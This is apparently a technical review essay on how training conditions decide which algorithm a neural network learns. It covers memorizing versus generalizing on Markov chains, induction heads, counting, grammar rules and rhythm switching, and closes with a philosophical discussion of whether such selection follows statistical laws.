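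Suppose that there are three states, A, B and C, and two training chains. The forward chain moves from A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.8, and from each state it stays put or goes the other way with probability 0.1 each. The backward chain does the same in the opposite direction. A network has read A B C A B C A. It can memorize, by identifying the training chain and using its probabilities, or generalize, by using only the counts in the sequence. Either way, it can count single states or neighbouring pairs, and the four strategies make different predictions:

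| Strategy | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalize from single states | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Generalize from pairs | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Memorize, identify the chain from single states | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Memorize, identify the chain from pairs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The generalizing strategies add one to every count. Both chains visit all three states equally often, so the frequencies of single states don't distinguish them, and the third strategy averages the two chains. The six pairs favour the forward chain by 8⁶, or about 262,000, to 1. The ranking changes on a new chain. If a chain that tends to stay put produces A A A A A, both training chains fit equally badly, and pair memorizing gives a probability of only 0.10 that the next state is A, compared with 0.71 for pair generalizing.

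### A map of the four strategies

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten states each in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They tested whether a network used pairs of consecutive states by shuffling the context, which destroys the pairs but keeps the single-state counts. They tested whether it memorized by giving it a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random ones.

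The networks memorized when trained on few chains and generalized when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they generalized only temporarily. With 128 chains, the error on new chains fell sharply at about step 600 and later rose again, while the error on training chains did not rise.

Park and colleagues also fitted each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies. They fitted the weights only on training chains, yet the weights predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. With 64 chains, the main weight moved from single-state generalizing to pair generalizing, and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to pair memorizing.

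Network width and the number of states also affected how many chains were needed for pair generalizing. Making the network four times wider raised the number sixteenfold, to 1,024. The wider network can still generalize, so the researchers infer that it needs more chains because it memorizes faster. With two states instead of ten, even 2,048 chains were not enough. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities to store, while a ten-state chain has 90.

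The third axis of their map is context length, and they report that changing it alone can change which strategy best describes a network. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, with 128 chains, ideal pair memorizing is close to its best after about 100 states and single-state memorizing after about 1,000, while pair generalizing needs about 10,000 to do comparably well. Memorizing therefore has a lower training loss at ordinary context lengths, which may explain why context length affects the strategy.

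### The circuits

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the map with a similar network of width 64 and traced the circuit behind each strategy. Their order parameters measure where attention goes:

| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Either single-state strategy | spread over the sequence | little role in telling the two apart |
| Pair generalizing | on the preceding state | on states that followed earlier occurrences of the present one |
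| Pair memorizing | on the preceding state | spread over the sequence |

These measurements clearly separate the two pair strategies. The researchers used the network's outputs and the traced circuits to distinguish the single-state strategies. They checked the circuits by disabling every connection outside them at the same time. After small corrections, the reduced networks kept much of their performance.

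Pair generalizing uses an induction head, which works in two steps. In the sequence A B C A B C A, the first attention layer adds to each state a record of the state before it, so both Bs carry the record "after A". At the final A, the second attention layer attends to the positions with that record, here the two Bs, and averages their states, which gives the share of times that each state has followed A. In the trained network, much of this information also passed through the first ordinary layer, which an induction head does not strictly need.

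Pair memorizing uses a different circuit, which the researchers call encoder-pool-decoder. The first attention layer and first ordinary layer turn each neighbouring pair into a list of numbers λ. The second attention layer averages these lists over the sequence, and the second ordinary layer ψ combines the average with the present state:

v = average of λ(previous state, state)

prediction = ψ(present state, v)

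The average v is a task vector that summarizes which chain produced the sequence. The encoder λ has to be nonlinear, because if it just added a code for the first state to a code for the second, v would depend only on single-state counts and would not distinguish the forward chain from the backward chain.

To test this account, the researchers took the task vector v from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network read a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities, starting from the current state of the second sequence. This is good evidence that v carries the chain's identity. The researchers also trained simple decoders on v. These recovered the chain's identity well when there were few enough chains for the network's width, but they recovered the pair counts poorly.

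In a simplified model with no induction head, the encoder-pool-decoder circuit also learned to predict new chains when M was large and v had at least about 100 entries, one for each pair of ten states. Finding this circuit in a network is therefore not enough to show that the network memorizes.

### A race at the first threshold

Gibson and colleagues describe two thresholds in the number of chains:

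| Number of chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | memorizing, with no pair generalizing at any stage |
| About 94 to 7,000 | pair generalizing first, then pair memorizing |
| Above about 7,000 | pair generalizing, which is expected to last |

All the networks start by generalizing from single states. Those below the first threshold then memorize using single states and gradually start to use pairs. Those above it abruptly form an induction head, at a time that hardly depends on M. Memorizing takes longer as M grows, so above the threshold the induction head forms first.

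The researchers located this threshold by checking whether the attention measure for the induction head passed 0.45 during training. Near the threshold, with 94 chains and 64 seeds, most networks either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

They explain the split by treating the network's prediction as a mixture:

g · (generalizing prediction) + (1 − g) · (memorizing prediction)

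Training raises g when the generalizing circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the other circuit does. The generalizing circuit's learning signal is multiplied by g, and the other circuit's by 1 − g, so an early lead grows even if the circuit that falls behind would eventually have predicted better.

Two interventions support this account. In the first, the researchers cut the learning signal for attention to the preceding state to a tenth, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the second, they gave the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning, not what the network can compute. The second speeds up memorizing but also supplies information that the network would otherwise have to infer from the context.

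It is less obvious why the induction head forms at all, because attention to the preceding state is useful only once the second layer can match that state, and the matching is useful only once the attention is in place. A simplified calculation suggests that neither change would help on its own at the start of training. Gibson and colleagues show that two weak statistical effects push training toward the induction head. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it has just left. When they removed this effect from the data, attention to the preceding state grew in proportion to the square of the training time instead of the training time itself, as their theory predicted. The theory also predicts how formation time depends on context length, but that prediction fails with the AdamW optimizer or rotary position codes, and the main network uses both.

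### How memorizing slows generalizing

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, earlier developed a theory of such a race for a simpler task. The network received a list of ℓ items, each with one of two labels, and then had to label a copy of one of them. It could copy the label from the list or recall it from training, which used M items in total. With ℓ = 100, networks recalled labels when M was well below 10,000 and copied them when M was well above that.

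In their simplified model, an attention head copies, an ordinary network memorizes, and the final logit is the sum of the two. Let β measure how strongly attention picks out the matching item and w how strongly its label counts. Early in training,

dw/dt = (c/ℓ)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/ℓ) · w · e^β

where c₂ is between 0 and 1 and c is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label. As memorizing improves, c falls and copying develops more slowly. Neither circuit interferes with the other directly. The memorizing circuit removes the loss that would have driven copying.

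If memorizing never progressed, copying would take a time of about

ℓ · √(2π) · e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the starting value of β. Memorizing M items takes a time proportional to M^0.7, which the researchers measured in separate networks without attention. Copying wins if its time is shorter, so the threshold should grow as ℓ^(1/0.7), or ℓ^1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. Doubling the context therefore raises the threshold about 2.7 times. This is a strong test, because the predicted exponent came from different networks. Those networks could also memorize 10,000 items almost perfectly, so limited capacity cannot explain the threshold in this task.

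The formula also predicts a long tail of learning times, because the time depends exponentially on β₀. Lowering β₀ by 1 makes learning to copy take 2.7 times as long. Nguyen and Reddy confirmed the long tail with at least 130 seeds at each context length. In about 250 runs near the threshold, networks either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn it.

As with the induction head, a small statistical effect sets the direction of learning. When the labels in a list are random, the more common label is slightly more likely to be right, which pushes w upward. When every list had exactly equal numbers of both labels, many more networks failed to learn copying.

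Copying was temporary only when weight decay acted more strongly on the attention head than on the memorizing part. The list always contains a copy of the item, so copying already gives the right answer and memorizing can't improve on it. On Markov chains, memorizing pairs gives better predictions than copying, so the loss itself can drive the later switch from copying to memorizing.

### Capacity at the second threshold

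Between the thresholds, Gibson and colleagues measured the wait from the appearance of pair generalizing until the training loss fell below the best that pair generalizing can achieve. Only memorizing can lower the loss that far. The wait followed

wait ∝ (M₂ − M)^(−γ), with γ ≈ 2 and M₂ ≈ 7,000

By this law, the wait is 4 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 100 times as long with 6,400. It becomes infinite at M₂. In a separate extrapolation, the share of chains that networks memorized reached zero at about 5,000 chains.

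The claim that generalization lasts forever above M₂ is a hypothesis, and no finite run can confirm it. The curve is based on medians of four seeds, and it could look much the same over the measured range if the time before generalization ends grew very quickly but stayed finite.

The proposed cause, limited capacity, is also a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from the simplified model of the memorizing circuit. In that model, the number of chains at which memorizing stopped being worthwhile grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, for vectors of up to about 100 entries. Removing a layer from the decoder reduced this number tenfold, while adding one to the encoder hardly changed it. The bottleneck therefore seems to be turning a task vector back into the right probabilities, more than telling the chains apart.

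If limited capacity causes this threshold, the threshold is compatible with the loss and complexity account, in which every finite list eventually favours memorizing. That account compares ideal predictors, and a network above M₂ would lack the capacity to implement the ideal memorizing predictor.

### Circuits that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that competing strategies can also help each other, whereas separate circuits in a race can only hold each other back. Their two-layer transformer received two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from one of the same two classes. The 12,800 classes kept their labels throughout training, so the network could either copy a label from the context or memorize the labels.

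The network first used an induction head to copy labels from the context, but later stopped. Its final, hybrid strategy used memorized labels to choose between the two labels in the context, ignoring which image each one accompanied. When neither label was correct, the network scored barely above chance.

The two strategies shared the second layer. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network hardly changed its behaviour at any point after the initial plateau. The network switched strategies because the first-layer heads stopped attending to the preceding position and started attending to the current one.

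Sharing helped copying to emerge. When the researchers changed the labels from one context to the next, so that only copying could work, a new network made little progress, but it learned quickly if given the second layer from the finished hybrid network. That layer might have kept traces of the earlier copying phase, so they repeated the test with a network trained on data where copying never worked. Its second layer enabled copying only if they took it after about 10 to 32 million training sequences, when the hybrid was partly formed. When they switched a network with a fully formed hybrid strategy to the ordinary data, copying never appeared.

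Singh and colleagues summarize this in a small model with four lists of numbers. Copying needs a, b and c, and the hybrid needs d, b and c. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two strategies, the loss is

(E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

Copying and the hybrid cooperate because they share b and c, and they compete through the last term. The hybrid forms more slowly because d is longer than a. If μ is positive, copying forms first but then disappears, because only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero. If μ is zero, copying remains.

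This suggested that copying would last if it were as accurate as the hybrid. When the researchers made the matching image in the context identical to the final one, copying persisted. Copying also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer version, but this is weaker evidence because it had not fully disappeared in the comparison run either.

The Markov-chain circuits also overlap, but in the first layer, where both pair strategies attend to the preceding state. They differ in the second layer. Forming an induction head might therefore help the network learn pair memorizing sooner, which swapping layers between checkpoints could test. The single-state memorizing that competes at the first threshold does not use this first-layer attention, so a simple race is more plausible there.

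### Task vectors, data per task and width

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined whether both strategies can work in one network. They trained six-layer transformers on sequences from six-state Markov chains. Three major chains generated 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of minor chains generated the other 10%.

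A chain's task vector is the network's average internal state on long sequences from that chain, minus the average over all chains. With three chains, the task vectors form the corners of a triangle. As the network reads more of a sequence, its internal state moves towards the corner for the chain that generated it, and its position closely follows the probabilities that an ideal memorizing predictor would assign to the chains. Moving the state to a chosen point in the triangle changed the predictions to match the mixture of chains at that point.

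On new chains, networks trained on many minor chains used directions almost at right angles to the triangle. Yan and colleagues disabled each set of directions and measured how much of the benefit of context was lost:

| Disabled directions | Loss of benefit on major chains | Loss of benefit on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Directions used for new chains | 2% | 100% |

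A loss above 100% means that predictions became worse than those made without context. The researchers chose the second set of directions because disabling them hurt predictions on other chains, so the 100% partly reflects that choice. The small effect on major chains is more informative. One network can therefore memorize frequent chains and also generalize to new ones, which a map with a single label for each network would not show.

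Adding minor chains moved the networks from memorizing to generalizing, but it also left less data for each minor chain. To separate the two changes, the researchers increased the minor chains' total share along with their number. The table gives the logarithm of the distance from the memorizing predictor divided by the distance from the generalizing one, so negative values mean memorizing:

| Minor chains | Total share fixed at 10% | Data per minor chain fixed |
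|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.15 | −1.28 |
| 16 | −2.99 | −1.63 |
| 64 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 256 | +0.90 | −0.56 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the switch is driven by the shrinking data per chain, not the number of chains. This fits the idea of a race, since a network that sees each chain less often takes longer to memorize it. But the two series had opposite outcomes only at 256 chains, where the second series also cut the major chains' share of the data from 90% to 60%. Yan and colleagues could not extend the second series to 1,024 chains because the minor chains would have needed more than 100% of the data. In the closest possible run, with half the intended data per chain, the network generalized.

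Widening the network from 32 to 512 moved the switch from about 32 minor chains to about 390, but never removed it. Park and colleagues found a larger effect, a sixteenfold shift from a fourfold increase in width. All these runs lasted 30,000 steps, so a wider network may have memorized more chains because it could store more or because it learned them faster.

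## Selection in attention layers, language tasks and recurrent networks

Most of the maps so far come from networks that learn algebra or infer a rule from synthetic prompts. For one simple attention layer, theory can predict where the boundary between two algorithms lies. Other experiments cover counting, grammar and rhythm, and include recurrent networks.

### Attention by position or by meaning

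An attention head can weight tokens (the symbols in its input) by their position or by their meaning. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice by training a student, which is an attention layer, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is a fixed function. Each input sentence has two tokens, x₁ and x₂, which are lists of d random numbers. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted average of both. A share ω of the weighting is fixed, at 0.6 for the token itself and 0.4 for the other token. The remaining share depends on the tokens' contents, through a hidden vector q*.

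The student adds a position vector to each token, p₁ for the first and p₂ = −p₁ for the second. It learns a single vector q, which gives each token a score:

sᵢ = q · (xᵢ + pᵢ)/√d

Token i then attends to token j in proportion to exp(sᵢsⱼ). If q points along p₁, the scores have a fixed part, m for the first token and −m for the second. With m = 0.45 and nothing else in the scores, each token attends to itself with weight 0.6, as in the teacher's fixed rule. If q points along q*, the position vectors have almost no effect and the contents determine the scores. Two tokens with scores of 1 and −1 each attend to themselves with weight 0.88, while two tokens that both score 1 attend equally to themselves and each other.

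The training loss has one minimum for the positional solution and another for the semantic solution. The order parameters are the overlaps of q with p₁ and with q*. Only the overlap with p₁ is above zero at the positional minimum, and only the overlap with q* is above zero at the semantic minimum.

Cui and colleagues derived the loss at both minima in the limit where d and the number of training sentences n go to infinity with a fixed ratio α = n/d. For a wide range of ω, the minimum with the lower loss changes from positional to semantic as α rises past a critical value. This is likely because the student already has the position vector but has to estimate all d entries of q* from the data. The critical value rises with ω, because the contents influence the answers less when ω is larger.

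Because the two minima are separate, both order parameters jump when the other minimum becomes the lower one. Behrens (2025), in *Phase transitions between mechanisms in small models of transformers*, compares this to a first-order transition in physics. The sharp transition is derived from the model itself in a stated limit, but the derivation is not fully rigorous because it assumes that a related algorithm converges. The equations could also have other solutions, although the researchers found none with a lower loss.

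Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed well with the theory, but the researchers started gradient descent at either p₁ or q*, and q* is already the solution the student is meant to learn. When they started from random weights and used Adam, some runs reached the positional minimum, some reached the semantic one, and many reached neither. In larger dimensions, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one. The theory therefore predicts which solution has the lowest loss, but training may find a different one.

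Whenever the student's best solution was positional, it had a higher error on new sentences than a simpler layer with fixed attention weights, which can use only positions. The student had a lower error than the simpler layer only at or above the critical amount of data.

### Two ways to count

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) maps two algorithms for a counting task. The network reads a sequence of letters and reports, for each position, how many times the letter there occurs in the whole sequence. For A B A, the answers are 2, 1, 2. The network has one attention layer followed by one hidden layer, and it has no position vectors.

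Suppose that the alphabet is A, B and C, with embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In relation-based counting, attention compares the letters. The sequence begins with an extra start symbol, whose embedding is (1, 1, 1). Each letter attends to every symbol with a weight equal to the product of their embeddings, which is 1 for the start symbol and for the same letter, and 0 for other letters. A skip connection adds the letter's own embedding once more:

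- At the first A: (1, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, 0) + (1, 0, 0) = (4, 1, 1), which sums to 6.
- At B: (0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 1) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 3, 1), which sums to 5.

With T letters in the alphabet, the sum always equals the count plus T + 1. Subtracting 4 gives 2 and 1, so one hidden unit is enough.

In inventory-based counting, attention averages the letters' embeddings, which gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) at every position. Adding the letter's own embedding gives (5/3, 1/3, 0) at A and (2/3, 4/3, 0) at B. The network has one hidden unit for each letter. Each unit subtracts 1 from its letter's entry and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 2/3 at A and 1/3 at B. Multiplying by the sequence length gives the counts, 2 and 1.

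The type of attention determines which method works. If the embedding has at least T entries, Behrens and colleagues prove that these numbers of hidden units are enough:

| Attention | Method | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Compares letters, no softmax | relation-based | 1 |
| Compares letters, with softmax and a start symbol | relation-based | 1 |
| Compares letters, with softmax but no start symbol | inventory-based | T |
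| Fixed weights, with or without softmax | inventory-based | T |

Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so a counting signal shared by every letter comes out with the same strength whatever the count. A start symbol solves this problem because its share of attention falls as the count rises. In the example, it receives 30% of the attention from A and 37% from B.

The researchers trained networks on sequences of ten letters from an alphabet of 32, using 14 embedding sizes and 14 hidden widths from 1 to 128, with five runs at each combination. The results largely matched the table. Without a start symbol, networks with softmax came close to perfect accuracy only when the embedding size and hidden width were both at least about 32. The trained weights differed from the constructed ones, but the networks the researchers inspected supported the two methods. In one network with a start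 symbol and only two hidden units, the attention to that symbol tracked the count.

When the embedding has fewer than T entries, the letters can't all be at right angles, so the count of one letter leaks into another. Small errors are harmless because the answer is a whole number. Softmax can also suppress the leakage by concentrating attention on identical letters. With softmax, either a start symbol or T hidden units allows an exact solution with an embedding size of

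⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2

For 32 letters this formula gives 8, although the paper's text gives 7. With fixed attention, the corresponding construction needs 29 entries, even if the embeddings are spread out as evenly as possible. The softmax construction needs more numerical precision as sequences get longer.

These results mainly show which algorithm a network can learn. Networks that can compare letters and have at least 32 hidden units could use either method, and their hidden weights showed signs of both. Behrens and colleagues do not establish which method such networks tend to use.

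Cui and colleagues show that the starting point of training can affect which solution a transformer learns. They trained a similar transformer to count, fixing some weights at zero so that it could use either only positions or only contents. Both versions counted nearly perfectly. In the position-only version, attention was almost the same for every sequence and the hidden layer did the counting, while in the content-only version, attention was stronger between identical letters. Both solutions hardly changed when the researchers unfroze the weights and continued training.

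### Word order or sentence structure

Zhao and colleagues compared seeds on a question-forming task whose training questions fit both a first-verb rule and a main-verb rule. The first-verb rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the main-verb rule turns it into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that the choice depends on other sentences in the training data, which the network only has to copy. Some of these have a clause between the subject and its verb (centre embedding), as in the unicorn sentence. In the others, any extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The copied sentences never show how to form a question, so they can affect the rule only indirectly.

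Each network trained on 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied sentences, with 50 seeds for each mix. All of them were perfect on familiar types of question. On questions that separate the rules, the results were:

| Copied sentences with centre embedding | Rule learned |
|---|---|
| 100% | usually the main-verb rule |
| 90% | main-verb in some stable runs, first-verb in others |
| 1% | the first-verb rule |
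| None | neither, with accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing |

Small changes in the mix had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded sentences with the other kind made the networks noticeably less likely to learn the main-verb rule. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded sentences left the networks with neither rule, perhaps because the remaining sentences varied too little.

At intermediate mixes, results varied across seeds in two ways. Among the stable runs, some ended near 100% accuracy on the separating questions and others near 0%. Many other runs were unstable, and their accuracy on these questions kept rising and falling during training while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The final scores formed two clearly separate groups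 only after they excluded the unstable runs. An unstable run's final score depends on when training stops, so a map based only on final scores can make one network that keeps changing look like a stable mixture of two rules.

Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of variety. They kept the number of sentences fixed, used only centre-embedded sentences for copying, and varied how many different grammatical structures these had. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks did not learn a general rule. With one structure, they applied the main-verb rule only to sentences that resembled it. Between 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the main-verb rule. When 99% of the copied sentences had no centre embedding, the networks went through the same three stages as variety increased, but ended up learning the first-verb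 rule. This supports the suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that a lack of variety kept some of their networks from learning the main-verb rule.

A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, needed no copied sentences. When 5% of the training sentences had centre embedding, most networks tended to match the verb to the nearest noun in sentences without centre embedding. When 50% had it, most matched the verb to its subject in both kinds of sentence. The evidence from both tasks is behavioural and does not identify the circuits behind the rules.

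Qin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pretraining on large amounts of text from Wikipedia or CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children, enabled transformers to learn the main-verb rule. This result fits the account because natural text contains centre embedding, but natural text also differs from the artificial sentences in many other ways. Comparing a few bodies of text does not locate a boundary either.

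### Rhythms in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can keep producing a signal after its input has ended. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes 20 such networks, each with 100 units, that differed only in their random seeds. A brief pulse set which of four frequency bands the network had to produce, ranging from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles per second. Training used only the average activity of all the units to measure error, so the network could use any mechanism that produced the right average.

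The study identifies three mechanisms for switching rhythm. Different units can become active, the average activity of each unit can shift so that the same units oscillate faster, or the timing of the units can change so that their oscillations cancel when averaged.

The seed affected which mechanism a network used to switch from 8–13 to 14–29 cycles per second. In 7 networks, the units mostly stopped producing the slower rhythm. In the other 13, the units kept producing it, but their oscillations could cancel out. In one of these 13, the slower oscillation nearly doubled in the average unit but almost vanished from the output. The networks formed two distinct groups on this measure, so the division does not depend much on the cut-off. With only 20 seeds, the estimate that 65% of networks fall in the second group has a margin of error of about 21 points.

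Other features were more consistent. The fastest rhythm depended on units that respond quickly: the correlation between a unit's response time and the size of its oscillation was −0.82, compared with −0.15 for the slowest rhythm. Holding the fastest 10% of units at their average activity typically eliminated both of the faster rhythms, while holding the slowest 10% left 96% of the fastest rhythm's power. Response times were learned, and starting them at 50 milliseconds, 200 milliseconds or widely varying values did not change the overall pattern. The task therefore constrained which units produced the fast rhythms more tightly than it constrained the switching mechanism. The researchers did not vary a condition to shift the 13-to-7 split, so the experiment can't show whether training conditions control it.

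### Energy cost as a constraint

The cancelling networks use some of their activity to produce oscillations that never reach the output. A penalty on activity might therefore favour the other mechanism, although the rhythm study did not test this. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) proposes more broadly that a few biological constraints, especially the need to save energy and the impossibility of negative firing rates, greatly narrow the range of algorithms a brain can learn.

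Their worked example is a small network without recurrence. It has to sort four points into two classes:

| Point | Class |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, Δ) | + |
| (1, −1, −Δ) | − |
| (−1, 1, −Δ) | − |
| (−1, −1, Δ) | + |

The network can read the class from the third coordinate, using two hidden units. Alternatively, it can use one hidden unit to recognize each point, which takes four units. If Δ is small, the first method needs large weights to amplify a weak signal. Taking the sum of squared weights as the energy cost, the cheapest versions cost

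third coordinate: 4/Δ

one unit per point: 8/√(2 + Δ²)

At Δ = 0.4, the penalty is 10 for using the third coordinate and 5.4 for recognizing each point, so recognizing each point has the lower penalty. At Δ = 1.2, the penalties are 3.3 and 4.3, so using the third coordinate has the lower one. The two are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82.

Earlier work had derived exactly the same crossing from how fast a network learns each solution. This example therefore can't distinguish selection by speed from selection by efficiency, the two explanations that also compete in work on grokking. The energy calculation compares only these two solutions, so it doesn't rule out a third with lower energy.

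Whittington and Dorrell also cite a case in which a recurrent network's architecture affects the algorithm it learns. On tasks that require remembering a sequence, ordinary recurrent networks learn to keep items in separate slots, as the prefrontal cortex appears to do. Networks with an external memory instead learn to track their position in the sequence, much as the hippocampal system tracks position in space.

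Many of Whittington and Dorrell's other examples concern how a network distributes variables among its neurons. For instance, two neurons representing two independent variables can use the least energy when each represents one, but a network could run the same algorithm with the variables mixed across both neurons. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", since testing it requires knowing both what a brain area computes and how. They note that for vision, researchers often do not know even the task.

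## Whether the selection of algorithms follows laws

The 20 rhythm networks had the same task and settings, yet 7 switched rhythm in one way and 13 in another. No single mechanism is true of all of them, but the proportions might be similar in the next batch of networks. This suggests a proposal about what a science of neural networks could generalize about. For a task T, training conditions C and an algorithm class A, let

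q(A | T, C) = the share of seeds for which training produces A

The proposal is that when many mechanisms can perform the same function, the stable object of study may be the rule that maps training conditions to a distribution over mechanisms. These conditions include the length of training, since a network can change algorithms as it trains. The rule must predict the share of networks that learn each mechanism under untested conditions, so a list of measured shares is not enough. The boundary that Zhong and colleagues drew has the right form because it is based on a logistic curve, which gives the probability of learning the clock algorithm at any attention rate and width.

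A rule about what share of networks learn a given algorithm can still be a law even though it allows exceptions. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, argues that biology has genuine laws and that they are statistical, notably in evolutionary theory.

### Three standards for a law

Philosophers traditionally required a law of nature to hold everywhere and always, without exceptions, and by necessity rather than by accident. Mendel's law of segregation has exceptions. According to the law, half of an organism's sex cells carry one member of each pair of genes and half carry the other, but some genes get into more than half. Biologists still use the law to explain and predict, so some philosophers have looked for standards that better fit this use.

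By one standard, a law should support claims about what would happen in cases that have not occurred. This standard goes back to Nelson Goodman, who asked why some generalizations extend to unseen cases and others do not. Even if all the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper, it doesn't follow that a coin of another metal would be copper if he put it there. James Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, considers this standard too loose without a further restriction. The generalization that every ball in an urn is red supports the claim that any ball someone drew from it would be red, but putting a green ball into the urn would not turn it red.

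Woodward's own standard is invariance under intervention. In an earlier paper, *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), Woodward sets conditions for an intervention on X that tests its effect on Y:

- The intervention is entirely responsible for the change in X.
- The generalization predicts that this change in X will change Y.
- The intervention affects Y only through X.
- The intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those through which X itself works.

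For example, barometer readings and storms are correlated because air pressure affects both. Intervening on the reading by nailing the needle at random positions would destroy the correlation. The force of a spring is proportional to its extension, F = −kX, and this remains true when someone stretches the spring, until it deforms or breaks. Invariance therefore has a threshold and comes in degrees. The barometer correlation holds under no intervention on the reading and does not explain storms. The spring rule holds under some interventions and gives a shallow explanation, while a fundamental law holds under many more.

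In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, Sandra Mitchell (2000) argues that every generalization depends on conditions, and proposes a standard based on how stable those conditions are across space and time. Galileo's law of free fall, with its usual value for the acceleration, depends on the mass of the Earth. Mendel's law depends on less stable conditions, the evolutionary circumstances that keep equal segregation advantageous. The less stable the conditions, the more a researcher has to know about a new case before applying the generalization to it. Stability is separate from strength, which runs from weak probabilities to certainty, so a rule about proportions can be weak but stable. In *Pragmatic Laws*, Mitchell connects stability and strength to Goodman's question, arguing that they determine how far people can extend a generalization beyond the observed cases.

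A generalization can be stable without being invariant. It is a very stable fact that every region of space has background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. But warming one region would not warm the others, so Woodward denies that the regularity explains the temperature anywhere. Conversely, a rule about a rare type of spring can be invariant even if hardly any such springs exist. Woodward also objects to Mitchell's single scale from accidents to laws, because some generalizations give no information about the results of interventions. In *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, Lange (1999) likewise argues that laws and accidents differ in kind.

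### Contingency in evolution and in training

*The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (John Beatty, 1995) provides a model for scepticism about laws of algorithm selection. Beatty argues that no generalization about living things is a law of biology, because each one either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes a contingent outcome of evolution.

Beatty distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of contingency. In the weaker form, circumstances change and evolution undoes what it once made common. In the stronger form, the same starting point and the same selection pressures lead to different outcomes, because mutations are random and different structures can do the same job. Darwin thought that orchids had evolved many different devices for cross-fertilization from one common form, in nearly the same circumstances.

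Beatty also considers laws that would predict a trait from the circumstances that favour it, much as the present proposal would predict an algorithm from training conditions. One example is Bergmann's rule, which states that within a warm-blooded species, races in colder climates tend to be larger, because a larger body has less surface for its size and loses heat more slowly. The rule has many exceptions, since thicker fur and burrowing also keep animals warm. Knowing the problem a species faces is therefore not enough to predict which trait it will evolve.

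Neural networks clearly show the stronger form of contingency. On the same mix of training sentences, some of Qin and colleagues' networks learned to move the main verb and others learned to move the first verb. But this mainly counts against rules that predict a single outcome. A rule that predicts what proportion of networks learn each algorithm would still hold if the proportions were repeatable. Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a videotape that would end differently at every replay, but nobody can rerun evolution to measure how often each ending occurs. Repeatability is far easier to check in networks. When Ootani repeated 300 training runs with slightly different rounding, the number that generalized changed only a little.

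Beatty expects biologists to keep arguing about how many cases each mechanism covers, rather than about which mechanism is correct. Under the proposal, a law would predict the share of cases each mechanism covers.

The other half of Beatty's dilemma also has a counterpart in neural networks. A proof by He and colleagues shows that one frequency comes to dominate each unit of an idealized network. This result is mathematical, so by Beatty's reasoning it isn't a distinctive law of neural networks. Whether real networks come close enough to the proof's assumptions is still an empirical question. If they do, the result can help predict and explain their behavior, whether or not anyone calls it a law.

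### Goal, environment and construction

Networks are artefacts, unlike orchids. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) describes an artefact in terms of its goal, its inner environment (its own structure) and the outer environment in which it works. The goal and the outer environment are often enough to predict behaviour. We can predict that many Arctic animals will be white without knowing much about their biology, and economists can predict how a profit-seeking firm will respond to a sales tax without studying how it makes decisions. For the same reason, artefacts with quite different inner environments can achieve the same goal in the same surroundings, as weight-driven and battery-driven clocks do.

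For a network, low training loss is the goal, the data are the outer environment, and the learned algorithm is part of the inner environment. We can predict from the goal and the data that a well-trained network will label familiar strings of parentheses correctly, but not whether it will count the parentheses or check their nesting.

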